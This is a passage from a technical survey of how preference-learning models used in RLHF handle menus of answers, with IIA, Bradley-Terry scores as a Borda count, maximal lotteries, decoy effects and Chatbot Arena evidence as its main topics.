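Such an example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Laddha and colleagues gave 14 language models sets of two, three or five conflicting instructions. They used the results from pairs to forecast which instruction would win in the larger sets. They scored these forecasts on a scale where a uniform guess gets 0% and a forecast made from the observed results gets 100%. Forecasts that took account of message order scored 60% to 76% for the Qwen 3 models but only 6% to 32% for the gpt-oss models. Pairs can therefore be quite informative or almost useless, depending on the chooser, though this test included no human choosers.

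### Why three-way choices reveal more

The two groups differ in how preferences for one answer are correlated with preferences for another. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) studied such correlations in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, using the correlated probit, a standard random-utility model. Each answer $i$ has a value $X_i$ that varies from person to person, and the values follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu_i$. The values can be correlated, as they would be for an answer and a reworded copy of it, whereas the noise behind Luce's rule is independent across answers.

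Under this model, the pairwise win rates are

$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right),\qquad s_{ij}^2=\operatorname{Var}(X_i)+\operatorname{Var}(X_j)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable and $s_{ij}$ measures how much people differ in their preference between $i$ and $j$. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce exactly the same pairwise rates. This remains true after they rule out differences that could never affect a choice, such as adding the same amount to every value.

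A win rate depends only on the ratio of the average gap between two options to the spread of that gap across people. A 60:40 split could come from a small gap with little disagreement or a large gap with a lot of it. There are also too few win rates to determine the unknowns. With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise rates, but $n(n-1)/2+n-2$ unknown means and covariances that can affect choices. Three options give three rates and four unknowns, and 16 options give 120 rates and 134 unknowns.

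The clearest case is when all the means are equal. The fraction inside $\Phi$ is then zero, so every pair splits 50:50 whatever the correlations are. But the correlations still affect choices from three. The chance that answer 1 comes first is

$$P(1\text{ first})=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X_1-X_2$ and $X_1-X_3$. Suppose that all three values have the same variance, and that the value of the short answer is independent of the other two. If $c$ is the correlation between the values of the long answer and the second long answer, then $\rho=(1+c)/2$.

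| Correlation $c$ between the two long answers | Short | Long | Second long |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (people who like one dislike the other) | 25.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0 (unrelated) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 42.8% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Close to 1 (near-copies) | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Luce's prediction is right when the values are unrelated. As the two long answers become near-copies, the shares approach those of "dog", "cat" and "feline". Someone with only pairwise votes couldn't tell the rows apart, because all three pairs tie in every row.

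Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that choosing the best of three options provides the missing information. A three-way choice, combined with a pairwise rate, reveals how common a full ranking is:

$$P(i\succ j\succ k)=P(j\succ k)-P(j\text{ first of three}).$$

In Group 1, for instance, 50% prefer B to A but only 20% choose B from all three. The other 30% must rank C first, B second and A last. With three options, three lines through one point divide a plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The pairwise rates determine how many standard deviations each line lies from the centre of the distribution, and the share of people in each slice then determines the angles between the lines. These distances and angles determine the means and covariances. For more than three options, the proof solves each set of three and joins the solutions. Two sets that share a pair of options must have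 the same spread for that pair, which puts both on the same scale.

The number of choices needed grows roughly as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of options and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error in any mean or covariance. Doubling the number of options or halving the acceptable error therefore requires about four times as much data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that no method can do much better, because every pair of options must appear in enough three-way choices.

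This growth rate is a poor guide to practical requirements, because the guarantee also contains a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Since six rankings share the probability, $\gamma$ is at most 1/6, which makes this factor at least $4.7\times10^{18}$. The true requirement may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of options that many people choose from, such as films. A chatbot writes new answers to every prompt, so a reward model would have to learn from the text which answers tend to appeal to the same people.

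The researchers then tried to predict a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. In one simulation with equal means and strong correlations, a probit model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time, while a logit model and a probit model trained on pairs were right only 50% of the time. The gains on real data were much smaller. On one set of sushi rankings, the probit model trained on three-way choices was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for logit and 65% for the probit model trained on pairs. On ratings of jokes and most of the film ratings, the probit model trained on three-way choices only matched logit.

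Correlations made more difference in choosing a menu. The menu chosen with the logit model included both fatty and lean tuna. The one chosen with the probit model trained on three-way choices replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who are less keen on tuna. But the researchers built the three-way choices from people's ratings and rankings, so none of these tests could detect a decoy effect. Some developers have since trained reward models on menus of four answers.

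Another solution is to ask each person two questions and keep the answers together. In Group 1, everyone who prefers C to A also prefers B to A, while in Group 2 nobody does. Separate, anonymous votes hide this difference because they don't show which answers came from the same person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes results showing that two comparisons per annotator can identify the whole mix of preferences in a group if those preferences have a simple enough structure. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise calls for richer feedback where the data hides subgroups with different preferences.

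Anonymous votes also don't show how strongly people feel. If half of a group slightly prefers one answer and half strongly prefers the other, the vote is 50:50, although the second answer would make people happier on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that nobody can learn the average reward across users from anonymous preferences. When annotators must choose one of the two answers, people who have no preference are also hard to distinguish from people who disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that a better estimator can't fix this, and considers letting annotators abstain or asking the same annotator again.

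### When annotators miss the difference

The examples above assume that people's votes reflect what they would think after reading carefully. In practice an annotator may overlook a wrong date, or choose the longer answer out of habit. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}(R_i-R_j).$$

Here $R_i$ is the value the annotator would give answer $i$ after careful thought. The multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ is how much attention the annotator pays to the difference between $R_i$ and $R_j$, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency, such as choosing whichever answer comes first. The Bradley-Terry model is the case where $\beta_{ij}=1$ and $\eta_{ij}=0$ for every pair. If two answers split the vote evenly, they may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that few annotators notice.

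Xing proves that passive comparisons, meaning votes recorded without any other measurement, can't separate reward, attention and default tendencies. The model can fit the votes perfectly with any rewards $R$ and any attention levels $\beta$ if the default tendencies are $\eta_{ij}=\ell_{ij}-\beta_{ij}(R_i-R_j)$, where $\ell_{ij}$ is the log-odds of the votes. For example, if A beats B 60:40, the log-odds are 0.41. With attention set to 1, it could be that A is better by 0.41 and annotators have no default, or that B is better by 1 and annotators have a default of 1.41 in favour of A. Both explanations predict the same votes, so more votes of the same kind can't show which is right.

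The problem is less severe if annotators have no defaults. The majority in each pair then prefers the better answer, so the votes show which answer is better but not by how much. Even so, uneven attention can mislead a reward model. Suppose A is the best answer, B the next best and C the worst, but A's advantages are subtle while B's advantage over C is obvious. A beats both B and C 60:40, and B beats C 88:12. Xing shows that the Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score, even though the majority is right in every pair.

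Attention matters for larger menus because adding an answer may change what people notice in the others. For example, a third answer with the correct date may make people notice the wrong date in another. Xing's model covers only pairs, so it doesn't address this effect.

Recording response times as well as votes could help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference. Response times gave more, as the average fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms typically record how long people take, so developers could use this information too. But a judgement about angles has a right answer, and a slow choice between two essays could just mean that the essays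 are long.

### Bradley-Terry scores as a Borda count

B's victory in Xing's example follows from a general property of Bradley-Terry training. Often no set of scores can match all the pairwise votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the example of three answers in a cycle, where two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Each result has log-odds of 0.69, so they add up to 2.08. Differences between scores must add up to zero around any cycle, so no scores fit. This can happen even if each person's preferences are consistent, for example with just three people who rank the answers XYZ, YZX and ZXY.

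Xing found traces of such cycles in Chatbot Arena, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of language models. The part of the voting pattern that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where scores explained everything except chance (p = 0.008). The mismatch is small but unlikely to be due to chance alone. Xing notes that it may come from combining different voters and prompts rather than from limited attention.

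When the scores can't match every pair, training finds a compromise. If every pair appears equally often, the loss is at its lowest when

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}P(i\succ j)\quad\text{for every answer }i.$$

The left side is the sum of the win rates that the scores predict for answer $i$, and the right side is the sum of its actual win rates. An answer with a higher actual total needs a higher score to make the two sides equal, so the final scores rank the answers by average win rate. In Xing's example, B ranks first because it wins 64% of the time on average (40% against A and 88% against C), while A wins 60%.

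Ranking options by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Each voter gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it, and the option with the most points wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell pointed out in 2024 that reward models trained on pairs follow this rule. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Zermelo's 1929 paper.

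*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequences with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

| | Points from 2 people | Points from 3 people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 each | 1 each | 7 |
| Blue | 0 each | 2 each | 6 |
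| Green | 1 each | 0 each | 2 |

Red wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue wins 3 to 2. Green is nobody's favourite, but it affects the result because red beats it 5 to 0 and blue beats it only 3 to 2. The researchers confirmed this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. After standard RLHF on comparisons of only red and blue, the model nearly always answered blue. When the comparisons included green, it nearly always answered red.

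The result also depends on how often green appears. If training draws both answers in each comparison at random from the same pool, red overtakes blue only when green makes up more than 20% of the pool. A language model that writes many rewordings of the green answer could therefore change which of the other two gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, though how well this works depends on how well similarity is measured.

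The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, which can cause other errors. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model with a simple linear form can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The ranking also depends on how developers process the labels. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The scores then rank answers by the number of rivals they beat, which would put blue first. Dong and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof that RLHF respects majorities if only one evaluator labels each pair.

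### Two conditions called IIA

Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because green changes the order of red and blue. They mean a condition on voting rules, which are methods of combining people's preferences. A voting rule satisfies the condition if its ordering of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use IIA to mean Luce's condition on odds, which concerns the choices themselves.

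Either can fail without the other for a given pair of options:

| Change | Group's choices | Bradley-Terry scores |
|---|---|---|
| Add "feline" to "dog" and "cat" | Odds of "dog" against "cat" go from 1:1 to 2:1 | "Dog" and "cat" stay tied |
| Add green to red and blue | Odds of blue against red stay at 3:2 | Red overtakes blue |

(The colour example does break Luce's condition for blue and green. Blue beats green 3 to 2 when they are alone, but with red available nobody chooses green.)

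A reward model's predictions always satisfy Luce's condition, but the training that produced its scores can still violate the voting condition. A proof that RLHF violates IIA in the voting sense is therefore not evidence that people have menu-dependent preferences, and the five people in the colour example do not have them. Adding a green answer to the candidates in best-of-n sampling also would not change the scores of the red and blue answers. Their order reverses only if green appears in the training data.

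### Maximal lotteries

To avoid such reversals, Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose that a chatbot should imitate a voting method called a maximal lottery. The method doesn't score each answer. It assigns each one a probability $p(a)$ of being the response, chosen so that no other set of probabilities $q$ would win more often in a head-to-head vote:

$$\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,q(b)\,\big[P(a\succ b)-P(b\succ a)\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for every }q.$$

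If one answer beats every rival by a majority, the lottery always returns it. For the five people above, it returns blue whether or not green is an option. If three answers form a cycle with equal majorities, each gets a probability of one third. Developers can approximate the lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer to those of competing models, including versions of itself. In the colour experiments, a model trained this way kept answering blue when green was added. When preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour.

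A proof by Gölz and colleagues, reported by Halpern and colleagues, also supports the method. It compares the average satisfaction a system achieves with the highest average possible. When people have different tastes and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the maximal lottery's worst-case result is almost the best that any method can guarantee from anonymous pairwise comparisons. When differences in satisfaction are large, the worst case for standard reward learning is at least about twice as bad.

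But a maximal lottery doesn't predict what people would choose from a larger menu, because it uses only pairwise votes. In both of Laddha's groups, A and B tie and each beats C, so any mixture of A and B is a maximal lottery. The method can't show that A is the favourite in one group and B in the other, and it gives no weight to C, which 30% of people like best. In the example with short, medium and long answers, it always returns the medium one, which only 10% of people would choose from the three.

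Near-copies can still cause problems too. Adding an exact duplicate makes no difference to the other answers, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding an extremely close copy can. If A beats B by 50.1% to 49.9%, the lottery always returns A. If we then add a slightly reworded version of A, which people prefer to the original by 51% to 49% but which loses to B by 49.9% to 50.1%, the three answers form a cycle and the lottery returns B 83% of the time. These figures are invented, but real vote counts would rarely be precise enough to rule out such a small change.

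The colour experiments used simulated voters with known rankings and a single prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that estimating real preferences is harder and question whether showing people pairs of sentences is a realistic way to do it. They add that an answer suitable for a comedy show may be wrong for an office, so votes collected in one setting may not apply in another.

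## Which models of choice let the other options matter?

Several models of choice let the other options matter, in one of two ways. Some keep each person's values fixed but allow for the tendency of people who like one option to like similar ones. This is enough to explain why a near-copy takes share mainly from the answer it copies. Others let one option's presence change the value of another, which is needed to explain an attraction effect.

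### Models with fixed values

The nested logit sorts options into groups called nests and assumes that the random parts of their values are correlated within each nest. For the Oppenheimer question, the long answer and its near-copy would share a nest, and the short answer would have one to itself. The chance of choosing answer $i$ is the chance of choosing its nest $B$, times the chance of choosing $i$ within that nest:

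$$P(i\mid A)=\frac{S_B^{\lambda_B}}{\sum_k S_k^{\lambda_k}}\times\frac{e^{r_i/\lambda_B}}{S_B},\qquad S_k=\sum_{j\in k\cap A}e^{r_j/\lambda_k}.$$

The dissimilarity parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the formula becomes Luce's rule, and near 0 the options in a nest are nearly copies of one another. If all three answers have a score of 0, the short answer gets $1/(1+2^\lambda)$ of the choices. That is 33% when $\lambda$ is 1, 41% at 0.5, and almost 50% near 0.

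Someone has to decide which options belong together, and this is easier to do for buses than for essays. In *Learning Choice Functions*, Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019) also tested a generalized version in which an option can belong partly to several nests. That version would suit an answer that resembles one alternative in content and another in tone.

The mixed logit needs no nests. It divides people into groups, applies Luce's rule within each group, and averages the results:

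$$P(i\mid A)=\sum_m \pi_m\,\frac{e^{r_i^{(m)}}}{\sum_{j\in A}e^{r_j^{(m)}}},$$

where $\pi_m$ is the size of group $m$ and $r_i^{(m)}$ is the score its members give option $i$. Suppose half the people score the short answer 4 points above each long one, and the other half do the reverse. The short answer then gets 49% and each long one gets 26%. Every individual obeys IIA, and only the pooled votes break it. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, note that with a continuous range of tastes in place of separate groups, the mixed logit is flexible enough to cover every random-utility model.

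The correlated probit from the previous section doesn't need nests either, but it takes more computing. With three or more options, its choice probabilities have no simple formula, so a computer has to approximate them.

In elimination by aspects, which Tversky published in 1972, each option has a set of aspects, such as brevity or detail, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. If brevity and detail have equal weight, the chooser starts with brevity half the time and takes the short answer. Otherwise the chooser starts with detail, and some small difference in wording decides between the two long answers. The shares are again 50% for the short answer and 25% for each long one.

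This is also a random-utility model. Picking aspects one at a time gives the same probabilities as picking a complete order of priority in advance and skipping any aspect that doesn't separate the remaining options. Each order of priority determines a ranking of all the options that is the same on every menu.

### Why fixed values rule out an attraction effect

As noted earlier, every random-utility model satisfies regularity. If $x$ has the highest value after option $y$ joins menu $A$, it also had the highest value before, so

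$$\{x\text{ is highest in }A\cup\{y\}\}\subseteq\{x\text{ is highest in }A\}\;\Rightarrow\;p(x,A\cup\{y\})\le p(x,A).$$

The proof assumes only that the menu doesn't affect the values. It holds for any shape of noise, any correlations and any number of groups, so making these more elaborate can't help a model reproduce Simonson's battery experiment, where the two shares added up to 126%.

The nested logit satisfies that assumption if $\lambda$ is at most 1. Suppose A and B score 0, a decoy scores −3, and A and the decoy share a nest with $\lambda=3$. Adding the decoy raises A's share from 50% to 53%. An estimate of $\lambda$ well above 1 may therefore mean that fixed values can't explain the choices, or that the researcher chose the wrong nests.

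The odds between A and B can change even when the values of the options stay fixed, as in the near-copy example. So an experiment that reports only how people split between A and B can't show whether the values changed.

### When the menu changes the values

In 1993, Tversky and Simonson proposed that the menu changes how much weight people give each attribute. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, write the value of option $x$ on menu $C$ as $w(C)^\top t_x$, where $t_x$ lists the option's attributes and $w(C)$ their weights. They illustrate the idea with an earlier experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people were more willing to drive 20 minutes to save \$5 on a \$10 item than on a \$120 one. Fixed weights on time and money can't explain this. Tversky and Simonson gave no method for learning $w$ from choices, so researchers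 had to design it by hand.

The universal logit goes to the opposite extreme. It gives each option a separate value $u(x\mid C)$ on every menu and puts those values into Luce's formula. It can match any choice probabilities whatever, and for the same reason it predicts nothing about a menu that nobody has tried. Seshadri and colleagues make it more useful by splitting each value into parts, an idea that goes back to Batsell and Polking in 1985:

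$$u(x\mid C)=\underbrace{v(x)}_{\text{intrinsic}}+\underbrace{\sum_{y}v(x\mid\{y\})}_{\text{single other options}}+\underbrace{\sum_{\{y,z\}}v(x\mid\{y,z\})+\cdots}_{\text{higher-order effects}}$$

Here $y$ and $z$ are other options on the menu. The second part is the effect each other option has on $x$ separately. The third is any further effect two or more of them have together.

For a decoy, suppose A and B both have an intrinsic value of 0 and decoy D has −3. D's presence adds 0.5 to A, and there are no other effects. A and B split the choices evenly when they are alone. With D on the menu,

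$$P(A)=\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{0}+e^{-3}}=\frac{1.649}{1.649+1+0.050}\approx 61\%,$$

while B gets 37% and D gets 2%. A's share has risen by 11 points, which breaks regularity. Without the extra 0.5, Luce's rule would have given A 49%.

Seshadri and colleagues' context-dependent model keeps the intrinsic values and the effects of single options, and drops everything else. The saving is large when there are many options:

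| Effects in the model | Free parameters | 4 options | 16 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic only (Luce's rule) | $n-1$ | 3 | 15 |
| Intrinsic and single other options | $n(n-1)-1$ | 11 | 239 |
| All | $(n-2)2^{n-1}+1$ | 17 | 458,753 |

A low-rank version gives each option two short lists of numbers, one for how other options affect it and one for how it affects them. With two numbers in each list, 16 options need only 64 parameters. Seshadri and colleagues call their model a "context dependent random utility model", but *Choosing to Rank* (2018) points out that it isn't a random-utility model in the usual sense, because the options' values depend on the menu.

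With only three options, the context-dependent model has as many parameters as the universal logit, so it can fit any pattern of choices. In one of Seshadri and colleagues' examples, an option gets 80% of the choices when all three are offered but only 11% when paired with either of the others. Testing the model's central assumption therefore requires at least four options.

Seshadri and colleagues prove that pairwise votes can't determine the model's parameters, and neither can any other dataset whose menus are all the same size. In the decoy example, suppose that D doesn't change A's value, and A's presence instead lowers D's value by 0.5. The pairwise votes stay the same: A and B tie, A beats D 97:3, and B beats D 95:5. But A's share on the three-way menu falls from 61% to 49%.

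Even with enough data, a non-zero effect can appear when nobody's values have changed. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits its model to invented market shares for Pepsi, Coke, 7-Up and Sprite. Coke and 7-Up split the market evenly on their own, but adding Pepsi leaves Coke with 1% and 7-Up with 50%. The fitted model correctly shows that Pepsi lowers Coke's value relative to 7-Up's. Yet a population with fixed rankings would produce exactly the same shares if half the people want a cola, half don't, and nearly everyone prefers Pepsi to Coke. The model's effect describes the pooled choices but doesn't explain why they changed.

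### Learning menu effects from attributes

The context-dependent model has separate parameters for every option, so it can't say anything about an option it has never seen. Tomlinson and Benson solve this by working with attributes. Their linear context logit gives option $i$ the value

$$u(i\mid C)=(\theta+A\,\bar{x}_C)^\top x_i,$$

where $x_i$ lists the option's attributes, $\theta$ holds their basic weights and $\bar{x}_C$ is the average of the attributes across the menu. Each entry of the matrix $A$ is the effect of one attribute's average on another attribute's weight. With $d$ attributes there are $d^2+d$ parameters, each with a plain meaning. For example, the fitted model suggests that people choose more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer have high star ratings, and that people who see more oily sushi are more averse to oiliness.

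Using only the average is a serious simplification, because two menus with the same average get the same weights even if only one contains an obvious decoy.

When a model describes answers by their attributes, pairs alone can sometimes determine all its parameters, but only because it assumes that intrinsic value is linear in each attribute. Suppose length $x$ is the only attribute, and an answer's value is $(1-\bar{x}_C)\,x$, so that people like length less when the answers are longer on average. Take three answers with lengths 0, 1 and 2. In pairs, the middle answer beats each of the others 62:38, and the other two tie. A fixed score of $x-x^2/2$ predicts exactly the same votes. But on the three-way menu the average length is 1, so the first model gives each answer a third, while the fixed score gives the middle answer 45%. If people choose as the first model describes, a neural reward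 model could easily learn a curved score like this one, which fits the pairs perfectly but is wrong about the larger menu.

Neural networks can also learn more complicated menu effects. Pfannschmidt and colleagues built two kinds, called FETA and FATE. FETA scores an option alongside each of the others and averages the results. FATE averages all the options into a summary of the menu, then scores each option against that summary. FETA's computation grows with the square of the menu's size, so 16 answers involve 120 pairs, while FATE's grows only in proportion to the number of answers.

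Such models can represent far more patterns of preference than a fixed score can. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018) counts the ways a model could rank every possible menu. With four options, fixed scores allow only 24, one for each order of the four. If every menu can have its own ranking, there are nearly 2 million.

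DeepHalo, the model by Zhang and colleagues, lets the researcher choose the largest group of options whose joint effect it can represent. In its basic form, one layer represents the effects of single options, a second adds the effects of pairs, and so on. This makes the model easier to interpret than an ordinary network, which mixes the effects of single options, pairs and larger groups together. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on shopping trips and then removed everything beyond pair effects, it fitted worse than a DeepHalo model limited to pair effects from the start.

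### How much do menu effects improve prediction?

Models that consider the whole menu have the largest advantage on tasks where the menu determines the right answer. Pfannschmidt and colleagues gave networks sets of ten handwritten digits and had them pick the digits that occurred most often. FATE, which considers the whole menu, scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while models that scored each digit separately got 0.60, no better than choosing every digit. The differences were much smaller on real hotel searches and web documents. For hotels, FATE scored 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the best model that scored each option separately. The researchers concluded that the real data had only limited menu dependence.

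The fairest comparison is with models that also break IIA but keep values fixed, because differences in taste could otherwise explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues include one such model, a mixed logit, in their tests on hotel bookings and trips around San Francisco. The table uses their results on held-out choices to show the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the option people chose. The context logit includes intrinsic values and the effects of single options, like the model of Seshadri and colleagues.

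| Data | Luce's rule | Mixed logit | Context logit | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 46.1% | 46.7% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Shopping trips | 17.8% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Commuting | 38.7% | 44.3% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

The mixed logit's improvement in log-probability over Luce's rule is half of DeepHalo's on hotels, 84% on shopping trips and 94% on commuting. Differences between people could therefore explain most of the failure of IIA in the travel data. But Seshadri and colleagues had found that their context-dependent model beat mixed logits on both sets of trips, so the ranking isn't settled. It may also depend on the amount of data, since the context logit did clearly better than the mixed logit with only a tenth of the shopping trips to learn from.

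Tomlinson and Benson's results vary with the kind of choice. They measured where each model ranked the option a person chose, with 0 for first place and 1 for last. Their fourth model is a mixture that includes menu effects.

| Data | Luce's rule | Linear context logit | Mixed logit | Mixture with menu effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expedia hotels | 0.386 | 0.380 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 0.294 | 0.266 | 0.293 | 0.280 |
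| Sushi | 0.273 | 0.274 | 0.272 | 0.273 |

For hotels, nearly all the improvement comes from allowing different tastes. For cars, where people in a survey chose among six hypothetical vehicles, the improvement comes from menu effects. Neither helps for sushi. But the hotel result depends on the measure. When Tomlinson and Benson compared the probability each model gave to the actual bookings, menu effects improved the fit more than differences in taste did.

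A standard reward model is a neural network that scores each option separately, so the most relevant comparison is between DeepHalo and that kind of network. Zhang and colleagues tested both, along with Luce's rule using a linear score, on 81,086 trips in London and 275,609 hotel searches on Expedia. Luce's rule predicted the right option for 64.4% of the trips, the separate-scoring network for 73.7%, and DeepHalo for 75.5%. For hotels, the figures were 22.1%, 23.0% and 24.4%. Most of DeepHalo's gain over Luce's rule on trips came from scoring each option better, while more than half of its gain on hotels came from taking the rest of the menu into account.

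None of this shows that the menus caused the choices. Expedia chooses which hotels to display partly based on what the person searched for. Someone who wants luxury will see expensive hotels and also be willing to pay for one, so that person's taste could look like an effect of the menu. Tomlinson and Benson therefore describe the effects they found as correlations. The decoy experiments avoid this problem when researchers assign the menus at random, but their datasets are much too small to train a neural network.

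The extra computing is manageable. DeepHalo took 202 seconds to train on the London trips, compared with 32 for the separate scorer. Effects beyond pairs also seem unnecessary, at least for shopping trips, where a DeepHalo model limited to pair effects fitted the data almost as well as one with effects of every order.

### Fitting a menu-dependent model to free text

An answer about Oppenheimer doesn't come with a list of attributes like a hotel's price and star rating. One substitute is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from a text or an image. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (Compiani, Morozov and Seiler, 2025) puts embeddings of product descriptions and photographs into a mixed logit. In a choice experiment, this predicted people's second choices substantially better than models that used standard attributes. Second choices show which products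 people regard as substitutes, so the result suggests that embeddings could also help identify near-copies among answers. But even with embeddings, a mixed logit can't produce an attraction effect.

With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the linear context logit would need 16.8 million parameters to model menu effects, and none of them would have a plain meaning like "price" or "oiliness". A low-rank version would need far fewer. Similarity alone also isn't enough to recognize a decoy. The model must detect that the padded answer is worse than the long one but not clearly worse than the short one, and an embedding that represents the topic well may not contain that information.

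Getting suitable data is the harder problem. The answers are new for each prompt, so a model has to learn general patterns, such as the effect of a padded copy, from many prompts. The data must include menus of different sizes and some pairs of answers that people judge both with and without a third answer. The researchers would also need to assign the menus at random and record who made each choice, to separate menu effects from differences in taste.

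Giving a model access to the other candidates doesn't always improve its choices. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose among options presented as text, such as tools and web-page elements. One version scored each candidate separately, while another used an attention layer that let the candidates' scores influence one another. Both versions added about the same number of parameters, and neither was consistently better. For instance, the attention version led 65.9% to 64.2% on one benchmark and trailed 71.6% to 74.2% on another.

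Li and colleagues also created tasks that can't be solved by scoring each option separately, such as choosing the tool with the median fee. The right choice is 20 when the fees are 10, 20 and 30, but it is 10 when 5 replaces 30. A third version of the model, which read all the candidates in one prompt, learned such tasks after training on examples of them. The attention version learned them less well. These tasks have correct answers, so the results don't show how a model would learn human preferences. But they suggest that a reward model would need training examples in which the menu changes the choice, and ordinary preference data contain only pairs.

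At least one team working on best-of-n selection has kept IIA. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a reward model that lets annotators reject every answer, which ordinary pairwise votes don't allow. The model uses Luce's rule with rejection as an extra option. The paper calls IIA a tolerable approximation in this setting, but says correlated alternatives would need a richer model of the noise. The near-copies in best-of-n sampling are likely to be correlated.

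## Do judgements of AI answers depend on which answers are compared?

Judgements of AI answers depend to some extent on which answers are compared. People's votes between two closely related chatbots are more one-sided than a single score per chatbot predicts. When AI judges choose from three answers and two come from related models, those two take votes mainly from each other, though the effect is small. We don't yet know whether decoy and compromise effects occur, because no published experiment appears to have added a dominated or extreme answer to a pair of chatbot answers and asked people to choose.

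### Votes between related models

Most of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million of its votes on 129 language models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they sorted the pairs of models by how closely the two were related. Some pairs were versions of one model, such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4. Others were different sizes of one generation, like Llama 3 8B and 70B, or shared only a developer. They then added a multiplier $k$ to the Bradley-Terry model:

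$$\log\frac{P(i\succ j)}{P(j\succ i)}=k_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of model $i$ and $k_{ij}$ is the same for every pair with the same relation. For unrelated models, $k$ is 1. A larger $k$ means that the votes are more decisive, or more one-sided, than the gap between the scores implies. With $k=1.37$, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier, 2023–24 | 95% interval | Multiplier, 2025 |
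|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Same lab, different generation | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

The last column comes from a later release of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. That release is too small to establish each multiplier separately, but taken together the multipliers differ from Bradley-Terry's prediction (p = 0.004).

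The likely reason is that related models share most of their strengths and weaknesses. Suppose some voters love bullet points and others hate them. This could easily decide a vote between two unrelated models, but two versions of one model probably use bullet points equally often, so the vote depends on the few things that differ. If one version is slightly better at those, it wins more consistently. In a random-utility model with normally distributed noise,

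$$k_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho_{ij}}},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the random parts of the two models' values and $\rho_0$ is the same correlation for unrelated models. If unrelated models have no correlation, the three multipliers imply correlations of 0.47 for versions, 0.37 for sizes and 0.20 for models from one lab. The true figures are probably higher, since unrelated models also learn from similar data.

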